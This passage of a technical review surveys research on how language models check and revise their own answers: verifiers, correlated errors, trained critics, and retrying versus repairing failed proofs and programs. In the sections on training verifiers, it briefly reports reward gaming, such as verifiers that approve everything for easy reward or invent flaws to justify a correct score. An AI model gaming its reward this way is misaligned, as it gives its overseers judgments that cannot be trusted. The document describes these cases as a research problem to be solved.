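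Lu and colleagues also found that the gain shrinks as the two models' solutions become more alike. A simple model shows why. Suppose a verifier solves the problem itself and accepts an attempt only if the two answers match. If the generator gives answer y with probability g(y), and the verifier arrives at y with probability v(y), then:

chance that an accepted answer is correct = g(correct) × v(correct) / Σ g(y) v(y)

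The sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the generator gives the correct answer 20% of the time, the wrong answer A 60% of the time, and the wrong answers B and C 10% of the time each. If it checks itself, v is the same as g, and only 9.5% of the accepted answers are correct. That is worse than the 20% it achieves without a check, because it keeps accepting A. If the verifier is also right only 20% of the time but gives B 60% of the time and A and C 10% each, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 23.5%, because its mistakes differ from the generator's.

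Another possible reason for lenient self-checking is that models favor their own writing. Several studies had reported such self-preference, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of them with a control. The usual test measures how strongly a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better answer from another model. The control replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% probability of being the better answer, but only 6.5 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers. Some judges kept a larger bias, such as Gemma-2-9B, for which 22.9 of 43.5 points remained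 on a test of helpfulness.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the effect to uncertainty, since a judge that can't solve a question often can't pick the better answer. However, their control only requires the third model's answer to be wrong, and that answer may contain the same mistake as the judge's own. In that case, the judge would be choosing the conclusion it reached itself, whichever model wrote the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against favoritism than against shared mistakes. Either way, hiding the author's identity from a verifier probably wouldn't help much.

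Shared mistakes are common, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and more often if they are related or more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

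*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked for the same effect between GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on graduate-level science questions. Models from both developers gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but with only 46 questions, the overlap was not statistically significant.

Two models that are both wrong are more likely to give the same answer on a multiple-choice test, which has only a few wrong options, than when writing programs or proofs, which can be wrong in many more ways. A verifier from another model family is still only a partial safeguard, and it may become a weaker one as models improve if more accurate models share more of their errors.

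### A self-check that is usually right

Even a verifier that usually chooses correctly may not be worth running. Tripathy and Krishnan worked with Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model that handles both images and text. Given a description such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left", the model draws a box around the object, sees its box on the image, and revises it twice. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

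Without special training, the model's accuracy was 79.6% when it gave a single answer but only 17.0% when it gave its last answer after two revisions. Tripathy and Krishnan then trained it to revise, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. After training, its first box was correct for 79.4% of the 505 test images. An oracle that picked the best of the three boxes for each image would have reached 82.0%, so perfect checking could have added at most 2.6 points.

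To replace the oracle, the model judged whether each of its own boxes was correct, and the system kept the box with the highest probability of "yes". This picked the best box 84.6% of the time, but accuracy was 76.2%, lower than with no revision. The first box was already the best for about 90% of the images, so always keeping it would have picked the best box more often than the self-check did. The few wrong choices also lowered accuracy more than the right ones raised it, because a bad revision could lose an object that the first box had found, while a good one usually just made a bad miss slightly smaller.

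The model's confidence was a poor guide throughout. It correlated only weakly with how well the box fitted (about 0.22) and averaged about 40%, even though most of the boxes were correct. Tripathy and Krishnan point out that a separately trained verifier might do better. Their result covers one small model and two revisions.

### What an oracle adds

An oracle's verdicts are always correct, but the generator still has to make use of them. On the logic-grid puzzles, Lin and colleagues also told GPT-4o truthfully whether its answer was right and, if it was wrong, gave it one more try. It reached 34.8%, only 1.8 points more than when it was told that its answer might be wrong. On the largest puzzles, it scored 0.5% with either message.

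An oracle helped far more when it chose among separate attempts. GPT-4o scored 60.3% when it wrote 32 solutions to each puzzle and the oracle picked a correct one if there was one. Some of that advantage comes from having 32 attempts instead of two. But a majority vote over 32 attempts reached only 38.0%, so most of the gain depended on knowing which solution to keep.

More informative feedback doesn't guarantee a better revision either. In another test, Tripathy and Krishnan drew the true box on the image in place of the model's own first box and asked for a revision. The revised box's average overlap with the true box was 0.68, compared with 0.67 when the image showed the model's own box, so the model hardly used the correct answer. The test was somewhat unfair, because the instructions told the model to find and correct errors in the box, even though it had none. A deliberately wrong box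 reduced the overlap to 0.61, though the model did not move its answer towards that box.

The table compares the three kinds of verifier, which a loop can also combine.

| Verifier | What it supplies | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A verdict, a diagnosis or both, with no knowledge beyond the generator's | Another run of the same model for each check | Accepts its own mistakes, or repeats a correct diagnosis that doesn't help |
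| A stronger model | A verdict, a diagnosis or both, with wider knowledge | A larger model to run or pay for and, in experiments, a check for leaked solutions | Misses well-argued errors, shares some of the generator's mistakes, or gives the solution away |
| An oracle | A reliable verdict, often without an explanation | Someone must supply the known answer, write the tests or state the problem formally | The generator learns that it failed but not what to change; a test suite used as an oracle may pass a wrong program |

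## Training a verifier to find the flaw

Training can make a model a better verifier, but the training data usually only label each attempt as right or wrong. Mathematics datasets come with final answers, so a program can produce thousands of these labels with little computation. A verifier can learn from them to tell whether an attempt is wrong, but they don't show where the error is.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) includes a problem about a sequence that starts 1, 2, 3, ..., 2020. Every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it, and the task is to find the value that the sequence approaches, rounded down. Qwen3-8B took the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010. The correct answer is 1347, because the larger starting terms enter more of the later averages and so count for more. The label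 for this attempt is just "wrong", so a verifier that rejected it for a nonexistent arithmetic slip would match the label as well as one that found the real mistake.

### Rewarding the verdict

The simplest approach ignores this difficulty and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The model reads a problem and an attempt, checks the attempt in writing, and earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) builds its training examples this way from the model's own solutions.

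In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to read two solutions at once and rate each from 0 to 10. For a wrong solution, the penalty was 0.11 for a rating of 0, 0.69 for a rating of 5 and 2.30 for a rating of 10, so confident mistakes were penalized most. They then had a model read the verifier's reasoning and write a final answer. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 67% to 68% and of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 65% to 71%. On the 2024 competition, Qwen3-8B's score did not change and Qwen3-32B's fell by a point. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so even the largest of these gains is about two problems.

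Rewarding a verifier only for its verdict may work better when the verifier checks more thoroughly. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B verifier to break a solution into steps and run Python code to check the calculations. It checks each solution twice, once forwards from the premises and once backwards from the answer. The verifier first imitated 15,000 checks that had reached the right verdict, then trained on 50,000 more examples with a reward for the verdict alone. After one revision, the generator scored 84.2% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 80.0% when an untrained Qwen3-4B gave the feedback. The gap was wider on the 2024 AIME, at 40.0% against 16.7%, though the score with the trained verifier fell to 33.3% after a second revision. The full check used 8,349 tokens on average, more than three times as many as the plain model used, so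 some of the gain comes from extra computation.

### Rewarding the revision

Feedback can also be judged by whether it helps the generator improve its answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a verifier when the generator's revised program passed its tests. Both models were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and they trained only the verifier.

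Before reinforcement learning, the verifier wrote critiques with access to the test results, then trained to reproduce those critiques without seeing the results. The table shows outcomes on contest programming problems after one revision. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Feedback | Programs that pass | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
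| Untrained verifier | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Verifier trained by imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Verifier trained by imitation, then reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Training by imitation produced a verifier that repaired more programs but also broke more, so there was no net gain. Reinforcement learning then removed most of the breakage. The final 11.76% matched the untrained verifier's result with access to the test results, so training made up for not having them.

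Feedback from the trained verifier also led to larger revisions. The average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.313, compared with 0.482 with the untrained model's feedback. This suggests the generator did more than patch the failed attempt, although a heavily rewritten program can still use the same algorithm.

Rewarding the revision has its own weakness, because a verifier can get a high reward without judging well. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Critique-RL* with Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, the verifier became too cautious and encouraged the generator to keep its answers. The generator was already right about two-thirds of the time, so a verifier that approved everything would have received a good reward. When the reward was changed to 1 for repairing a wrong answer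 but only 0.2 for preserving a right one, the verifier became too aggressive, and its advice led the generator to turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

To address this, they trained the verifier in two stages. The first stage rewarded correct verdicts. The second rewarded successful revisions, while keeping a smaller reward for the verdict and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. On competition mathematics, the generator scored 36.9% without a verifier, 46.1% with one trained by Xie and colleagues' method and 48.6% with the two-stage verifier. Verdict accuracy rose much more, from 69.3% with Xie and colleagues' method to 82.8%. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar pattern when training a 9-billion-parameter model to build web pages. Training with either reward alone worked less well than introducing the two in stages.

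A successful revision doesn't prove that the feedback was right, since the generator may have ignored it and solved the problem again. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore gives a reward only when the feedback identifies a real weakness, the generator follows it, and the revision improves in that respect. The verifier and generator train in turn, so that the feedback continues to suit what the generator can do.

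### Grading the critique

The most direct way to reward a good diagnosis is to have someone grade it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier wrote an analysis and a score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'.

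With that reward alone, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score and invent the flaw. So the experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

reward = format (0 or 1) × closeness of score × meta-verifier's grade

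Because the reward terms are multiplied, a correct score backed by an invented fault now receives no reward if the meta-verifier detects the invention. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of that rise may come from the verifier fitting its analyses to the meta-verifier's grading rather than improving them.

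Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, which also let Shao and colleagues label new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote many independent analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier voted several times on every analysis that reported a fault. If the votes confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed no faults, it received full marks. Unclear cases were sent to an expert or discarded. This process entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

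The graders were also used to train the generator to assess its own proofs, because it tended to call them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect therefore gets a reward of 0, but it can get up to 0.24 by explaining what is wrong with the proof.

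### A teacher that sees the solution

Expert grades are expensive. Wu and Raghunathan's method, self-trained verification, replaces them with reference solutions. Their idea is that a model which can't find a mistake unaided may find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. The same model can then play two parts, a teacher that sees the reference solution and a student that doesn't. Training works as follows:

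1. The generator attempts a training problem.
2. The student reads the problem and the attempt, and writes a verdict and feedback.
3. The teacher reads the same material plus the reference solution. At each point in the student's text, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A separate reward for correct verdicts runs alongside. After training, the student works alone, without reference solutions. If x is the problem, y the attempt and y* the reference, training minimizes:

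L(θ) = E[ D( V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*) ) ] + λ × L_verdict(θ)

V_θ is the student, with weights θ, and V* is the teacher. E is an average over problems and attempts, L_verdict is the loss from the verdict reward, and λ sets how much that loss counts. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. Suppose the student is about to name the faulty step and gives "sum" a probability of 80% and "average" 20%, while the teacher gives the reverse. The divergence at that word is 0.19, and training would shift the student towards "average".

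Wu and Raghunathan also tried the more obvious method, training the student to copy feedback written by the teacher, but it gave no improvement. They think this is because a copying student is trained only to continue the teacher's sentences. In use it has to continue its own, and training hasn't covered what to do after it writes something the teacher wouldn't have. In the four steps above, the student writes the text and the teacher responds to it, so the student gets corrections for the kind of sentence it produces. Wu and Raghunathan didn't test this explanation separately, and they don't claim that their method is better than copying in general. But Xie and colleagues' verifier also gained nothing overall from imitation, and it improved a good deal from training on its own critiques.

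### Results on hard problems

In the main experiment, Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. They sorted competition problems by how often the model solved them in 32 attempts. The "hard" set contained problems it solved at least once but less than 20% of the time, and the "hardest" set contained those it never solved. Each test set had about 150 problems after they removed any that closely resembled a training problem. They ran 32 independent loops on each problem, with up to 20 rounds of checking and revision. They then repeated the experiment on questions from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

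| System | Hardest mathematics | Hard mathematics | Hardest science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | – | – | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained self-verifier | – | 20.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 5.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 2.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, no verification | – | – | 8.0% | 23.6% |

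The other ways of training the verifier improved the mathematics results much less. Rewarding only the verdict helped slightly. A version of Shao and colleagues' method had little effect, but this wasn't a full test of the method, because Wu and Raghunathan had no access to the original meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead.

The comparison with larger models is less impressive because Qwen3-32B had one attempt at each problem, while the smaller model could revise its answer up to 20 times, with a verifier checking each version. Size also doesn't seem to matter much on the science questions, where the 235-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 32-billion one.

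Training the generator directly also improved mathematics results more than training the verifier did. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training problems, Qwen3-8B solved 10.8% of the hardest problems and 37.2% of the hard ones on its first attempt. Both figures are well above what the original generator reached after 20 rounds with the trained verifier. One reason to train a verifier is that it takes less compute, because its outputs are shorter. A verifier can also still help after the generator has been trained. One trained in the same way from the improved generator raised that generator's results further.

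Success on the hardest set also doesn't prove that the loop solved problems the model could never solve before, since 32 failed attempts don't rule out a low but nonzero success rate.

With a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, the 8-billion generator solved 26.4% of the hard mathematics problems, only one point less than with a trained verifier of its own size. With a trained 1.7-billion verifier, it solved 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion one. A loop that needs many checks could therefore use a much smaller verifier to save compute.

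### What the written feedback adds

A trained verifier could help the generator by judging solutions more accurately or by explaining their flaws better. To separate these effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and changed only the feedback. In the baseline, the generator received the same message after every failure, "Your solution appears to be incorrect." Compared with that baseline, feedback from the untrained verifier raised success on hard mathematics problems by 5.2 percentage points, and feedback from the trained verifier raised it by a further 3.2 points.

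This test is close to the control that the algorithm experiment lacked. The generator received a message in every condition, so the 5.2-point difference must come from the message's content or length. Feedback also provided most of its benefit without training the verifier, as long as something else supplied a correct verdict. Training also improves the verdicts themselves, which help determine when to accept an answer, but this test does not measure that improvement.

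In Wu and Raghunathan's examples, the untrained verifier accepted the answer of 1010 on the sequence problem. The trained one rejected it and wrote that the solver "incorrectly assumes the limit is the average of the first 2020 terms", which is the actual mistake. The untrained verifier also sometimes rejected an attempt, then argued against its own verdict and concluded that the answer was correct.

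Some of the trained verifier's feedback is still confused. On a math problem about a watch that loses two and a half minutes a day, the verifier criticized the solver for calculating an elapsed time of 140 hours, then gave 140 hours as the correct time. The solver's mistake was applying the daily loss to the time shown on the watch instead of the true time, and the feedback came close to identifying this only in its last sentence.

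The feedback also goes beyond diagnosis by including advice on which method to try next. After rejecting a geometry solution, the verifier recommended coordinate geometry and vectors. It had no reference solution to leak for that problem. Zhao and colleagues' verifier, however, had instructions not to mention the correct solution, so the gains in the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing.

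### Does seeing the solution reveal the mistake?

Self-trained verification depends on the teacher finding the fault when given the solution. Two later studies raise doubts about how often it can. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave worked solutions to Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models used them well for solving problems. When the 8-billion model continued from a partial solution that contained an error, it reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time with the reference and 63.0% without it. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, the three models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, and the two larger models flagged fewer with the reference than without it. A model can apparently recover from an error by following the reference, without identifying the error.

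That test was harder than the teacher's job in one respect, because the partial solutions had no final answer to check. Wu and Raghunathan's teacher was given a finished attempt and could compare the attempt's answer with the right one, which showed that there was a fault to find.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested something closer to this by giving models a reference solution and a finished wrong attempt by Qwen3-1.7B, then asking for a list of errors with quotations. Qwen3-8B quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 22% to 27% of the attempts, depending on the type of problem. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18% to 21% of its own attempts, and GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67%. If Wu and Raghunathan's teacher was no better than the Qwen3 models, it probably missed the exact fault in most attempts. The student may have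 learned more about recognizing wrong answers and giving sensible general advice than about finding the faulty step, which would fit the modest 3.2-point gain from better feedback.

Maniparambil and colleagues also found that a model shown the solution gave little sign of where the error was if it only assigned probabilities to the solver's words. It did much better when it wrote a critique first. The teacher in self-trained verification also only assigns probabilities, but to the words of a critique, so the result may not carry over. Still, the teacher might guide the student better if it first wrote out its own search for the error.

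They applied that idea to training solvers. A model is given the solution and writes a critique of the failed attempt, which the teacher reads before assigning its probabilities. The quotation in the critique mostly determined where the teacher's probabilities changed, and the explanation mostly determined whether they moved away from the mistake, so a diagnosis seems to need both. The training experiments used only 320 puzzles and 100 steps.

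If a student improves after training with a teacher that sees the solution, the improvement alone doesn't show that the solution was responsible. Qiu and Agarwal trained solvers with such teachers and found the largest gains when the teacher used its long reasoning mode and the student didn't. In that setup, a teacher that saw only the problem did at least as well, and 8.6 points better for the 8-billion-parameter model. Repeating Wu and Raghunathan's training without the reference solution would show how much the solution contributed to their verifier.

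### Training the generator inside the loop

A generator trained only to solve problems in one attempt hasn't been trained to use feedback. Wu and Raghunathan therefore further trained the generator inside the loop after it had finished ordinary reinforcement learning. It attempted a problem, received feedback from the trained verifier, revised its answer, and received a reward if the final answer matched the known one. The verifier's weights stayed fixed. Because the verifier didn't determine the reward, the generator couldn't earn it by getting the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

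With the verifier present, success on the hardest problems reached 27.3% by the last round, compared with 16.1% for a generator that had continued with ordinary training. More surprisingly, first attempts, made before any feedback, also improved, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no gain.

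Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from diagnoses builds more general reasoning skills. A simpler possibility is that feedback lets the model learn from more problems. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so, as Maniparambil and colleagues point out, the model learns nothing when all of them fail. Feedback can turn some of those failures into correct solutions, which the model can then learn from. Since the same weights produce its first attempts, those can improve too.

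The quality of the diagnosis seems to matter less for this effect than the practice of revising. When the generator wrote its own feedback, with no trained verifier or reference solutions, first-attempt success across both problem sets rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. With feedback from the trained verifier, it rose to 31.2%, so self-written feedback produced about four-fifths as much improvement. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, when success reached 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

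Wu and Raghunathan ran only one iteration of this training. The better generator could supply harder mistakes for training the next verifier, but they haven't shown that the gains would continue. They also leave open whether the method works for larger models, for code or for open-ended reasoning, and how best to divide computation among training the generator, training the verifier and running more rounds.

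## Repairing a failed attempt or starting afresh

In the algorithm experiment, the generator continued from its earlier failures in every trial, with or without a verifier. The results therefore don't show whether the generator would have done better if Zhao and colleagues had cleared the conversation after each failure and given it the task again.

Besides the problem, the prompt for the next attempt can contain an instruction to produce a correct answer, a notice that an earlier attempt failed, the failed attempt itself, and a diagnosis or error message. Resampling uses the problem alone, or the problem and the instruction. A typical refinement loop uses all of these, so a gain doesn't show which part produced it.

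### The gain from asking again

An extra attempt raises the chance of success even without new information. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 59% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). If a refinement loop with four attempts succeeds 50% of the time, it gains 30 percentage points over a single attempt but does worse than four independent attempts. A fair test has to give refinement and independent attempts the same budget.

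In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 56.6% of 378 Python tasks at the first attempt. With up to eight retries, it solved 74.9% when each retry started afresh and 68.8% when each retry showed it the failed program and the test output. The 12.2-point gain from the first attempt to retries with feedback is therefore not evidence that the feedback helped.

### One failed proof, many prompts

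Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested the parts of the prompt separately. Their models wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When a proof fails, the Lean compiler returns an error message. The compiler is close to an oracle because it accepts only valid proofs.

The problems were difficult ones from MiniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated competition mathematics. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, a general model run with its thinking mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specializes in Lean. For each problem, Li and Li chose one of the model's own failed proofs and kept it fixed. They sampled four new proofs from each version of the prompt and counted the problems with at least one valid proof. In the table, every row from the third onwards includes the instruction ("Produce a correct, complete proof.") and a notice that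 an earlier attempt had failed.

| Added to the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
| Instruction only (plain retrying) | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| + failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| + failed proof and its compiler error | 40 | 12 |
| + failed proof and a random wrong error | 26 | 16 |
| + failed proof and a similar wrong error | 27 | 12 |
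| + compiler error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| + random wrong error, without the proof | 39 | 32 |
| + similar wrong error, without the proof | 47 | 32 |
| + another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Adding the failed proof did the most harm. When it was added to the instruction and notice, Qwen's solve rate fell by 9.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 15.6) and DeepSeek-Prover's by 15.3 points (9.5 to 21.9). With the compiler error as well, Qwen recovered to 40 problems, 3.0 points below plain retrying. The interval runs from 8.4 points below to 2.4 above, so the data don't show which of those two prompts was better for Qwen. DeepSeek-Prover's solve rate was 16.1 points lower with the failed proof and error than with plain retrying (10.2 to 22.6).

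When the repair prompt gave Qwen the failed proof and the error, its average success was about the same as with plain retrying (106 of 668 proofs were valid, compared with 110 of 668). Its coverage was slightly lower, because the valid proofs were for fewer distinct problems.

Small changes in wording changed Qwen's score a lot. The instruction alone raised it from 15 to 45 and the failure notice alone raised it to 46, but the two together raised it only to 33. When Li and Li put a string of random words before the instruction, Qwen solved between 42 and 49 problems, depending on the string. A gap of a few problems between two prompts therefore means little, and a badly worded baseline can make feedback look useful. The harm from the failed proof is more robust. Without the instruction, adding the proof to the notice still cut Qwen's score from 46 to 23 and DeepSeek-Prover's from 32 to 8.

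### Copying the failed proof

Li and Li's results also give a direct measure of anchoring. When the prompt included the failed proof, 16.6% of Qwen's new proofs and 60.8% of DeepSeek-Prover's were identical to it except for comments and spacing. None of these copies could succeed, since the compiler had already rejected the original.

The harm came from the model's own failed attempt at the same problem, not from the longer prompt. Li and Li tested this by replacing the failed proof with a failed proof of a different theorem. The rate at which models copied their own earlier proof fell to 0.6% for Qwen and 1.6% for DeepSeek-Prover, and both solved about as many problems as they did with no proof in the prompt.

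Giving Qwen the correct error message reduced its exact copying to 11.4%, but the share of near-copies hardly changed. Qwen seems to have kept most of the old proof and edited the faulty part, which is what a repair prompt is meant to produce. This works only if the plan of the proof is sound.

### When the error message helped

Qwen's recovery from 18 solved problems to 40 depended on having the right error message. When given another problem's error, it solved only 26 or 27. In the "similar" version of this control, the wrong error had the same broad type and about the same length as the right one, so the presence of an error message alone can't explain the recovery.

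Most of the recovery came from 50 problems on which Qwen's failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language that the current compiler rejects. On those problems, the error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number rose from 10 to 15, which could be chance. Often the only useful information in the message was that the proof used an outdated keyword. Even on the Lean 3 problems, plain retrying solved more than repair did, 31 compared with 25.

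DeepSeek-Prover may have gained nothing because it didn't know how to fix its errors. In 18 of its failed proofs, the error message reported an unknown lemma. Each lemma's name had been valid in the 2024 version of Lean's mathematical library, but the maintainers had since changed it. The messages identified the fault correctly but didn't give the new name, and the model usually used the old one again. The same problem can arise when a generative verifier names a fault that the generator doesn't know how to fix.

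When the prompt left out the failed proof, the content of the error message made no detectable difference to either model. In a larger comparison with 16 attempts per problem, Qwen did 1.7 points better with the correct error message than with a random wrong one, with an interval from −2.1 to 5.6.

Li and Li also tried a method closer to a written diagnosis, in which Qwen read the failed proof and the error and wrote a critique of three to five sentences. The next prompt included the critique but not the proof. This method solved 42 problems, compared with 45 for plain retrying, and 118 of its 668 proofs were valid, compared with 110. Neither difference is statistically significant.

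### Sixty-four attempts

One round of repair may be too few for feedback to help. Li and Li therefore ran a longer experiment, with a separate set of 11 problems for each model. In each refinement condition, they ran ten trials per problem, of up to 64 attempts each. The prompt kept as much of the recent history as would fit, typically the last 7 attempts for Qwen and the last 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. For comparison, they calculated pass@64 from 640 fresh attempts at each problem.

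| History in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh attempts) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and their errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and similar wrong errors | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Similar wrong errors only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

Adding the correct errors to a history of failed proofs doubled Qwen's success rate, but repair still finished 18.3 points behind fresh attempts. With only 11 problems, the interval is wide, from 41.8 points behind to 5.3 ahead. Repair still trailed when Li and Li left out any single problem. DeepSeek-Prover's deficit was 50.7 points (34.5 to 66.4), and the errors didn't reduce it.

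Keeping the errors and discarding the proofs removed most of the damage for both models, but neither showed a clear gain over fresh attempts. DeepSeek-Prover did better with wrong errors than with right ones. That result rests on six problems, and one of two statistical tests doesn't support it, so it's probably not worth explaining.

Repetition can explain part of the loss. With failed proofs and their errors in the prompt, 65.7% of Qwen's attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof from the same trial. At that rate, 64 attempts contain only about 22 new proofs. Sixteen fresh attempts solved 45.6%, about the same as 64 repair attempts with errors included. With failed proofs alone, 73.9% of the attempts were repeats, leaving about 17 new proofs, but they solved only 22.7%, half of what 16 fresh attempts achieved. So the new proofs must also have been worse, perhaps because many were near-copies.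 This calculation is rough because failed trials contribute more attempts to the repetition rate than trials that succeed early. Li and Li don't claim that copying caused the lower success.

### The same test in small code models

Two studies of small code models used placebo controls, in which the retry prompt has the form of feedback without its content. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-task pairs, all Python tasks on which eight earlier attempts had failed. Each model then had four more attempts under each condition. The models solved 26 of the 290 with fresh attempts, 8 when shown the failed program, and 26 when also given up to six facts about the tests it had failed. When generic bullet points replaced those facts as a placebo, they solved 11.

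These results look a lot like Qwen's in Lean. The failed attempt hurts performance, and adding correct information about the fault brings it back to the level of starting again. However, the advantage of real facts over generic ones reversed in a separate sample of 60 pairs, so its size is uncertain.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* found no such advantage. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% both with a bare failure notice and with the real test output. The studies' results may differ because İşcan kept only tasks on which eight attempts had already failed. In both studies, feedback didn't beat fresh attempts.

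When the prompt contained the previous program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding two solved examples from other tasks had no detectable effect, which matches Li and Li's result with another theorem's proof.

In one condition, the model had to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program. This prompt weakened the anchoring and was the best of the repair prompts at 3 and 7 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the model solved 82.8% of tasks with it, against 82.0% with fresh attempts. That difference could easily be chance, and the diagnosis prompt used 2.5 times as many output tokens as fresh attempts.

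The study reports that the harm from anchoring falls as models improve, with a correlation of 0.96 between a model's first-attempt accuracy and its loss from seeing the failed program. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a repair prompt can only do harm on tasks where the first attempt failed, and a better model has fewer of them. Divided by the share of tasks that the model failed at first, the loss is between 14% and 18% in the four configurations with models of up to 3 billion parameters, 11% for a 6.7-billion model and 7% for a 7-billion one. The loss is therefore still lower for the largest models, but there are only two of them.

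### Why sequential attempts fall behind

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5. Parallel sampling starts every attempt afresh, while sequential sampling includes earlier attempts in the prompt for each new one. Parallel sampling did better on competition mathematics and programming, and Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap.

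In programming, parallel sampling still outperformed sequential sampling when Gu and colleagues applied the same selection method to both, though the gap narrowed. Without this control, parallel sampling could have an unfair advantage, because it usually chooses among several answers, for example by majority vote, whereas sequential sampling uses its last answer. With a perfect selector, the gap often grew. The sequential attempts therefore contained fewer correct solutions, which better selection can't fix.

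Prompt length does not seem to explain why sequential sampling trailed. It still trailed when the prompt contained only the most recent solution, which made the prompt little longer than a fresh one. Gu and colleagues also put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy hardly changed (62.2% without the code and 63.2% with the most). However, Rodionov and colleagues found that unrelated material lowered some models' accuracy, so length may still matter in other settings.

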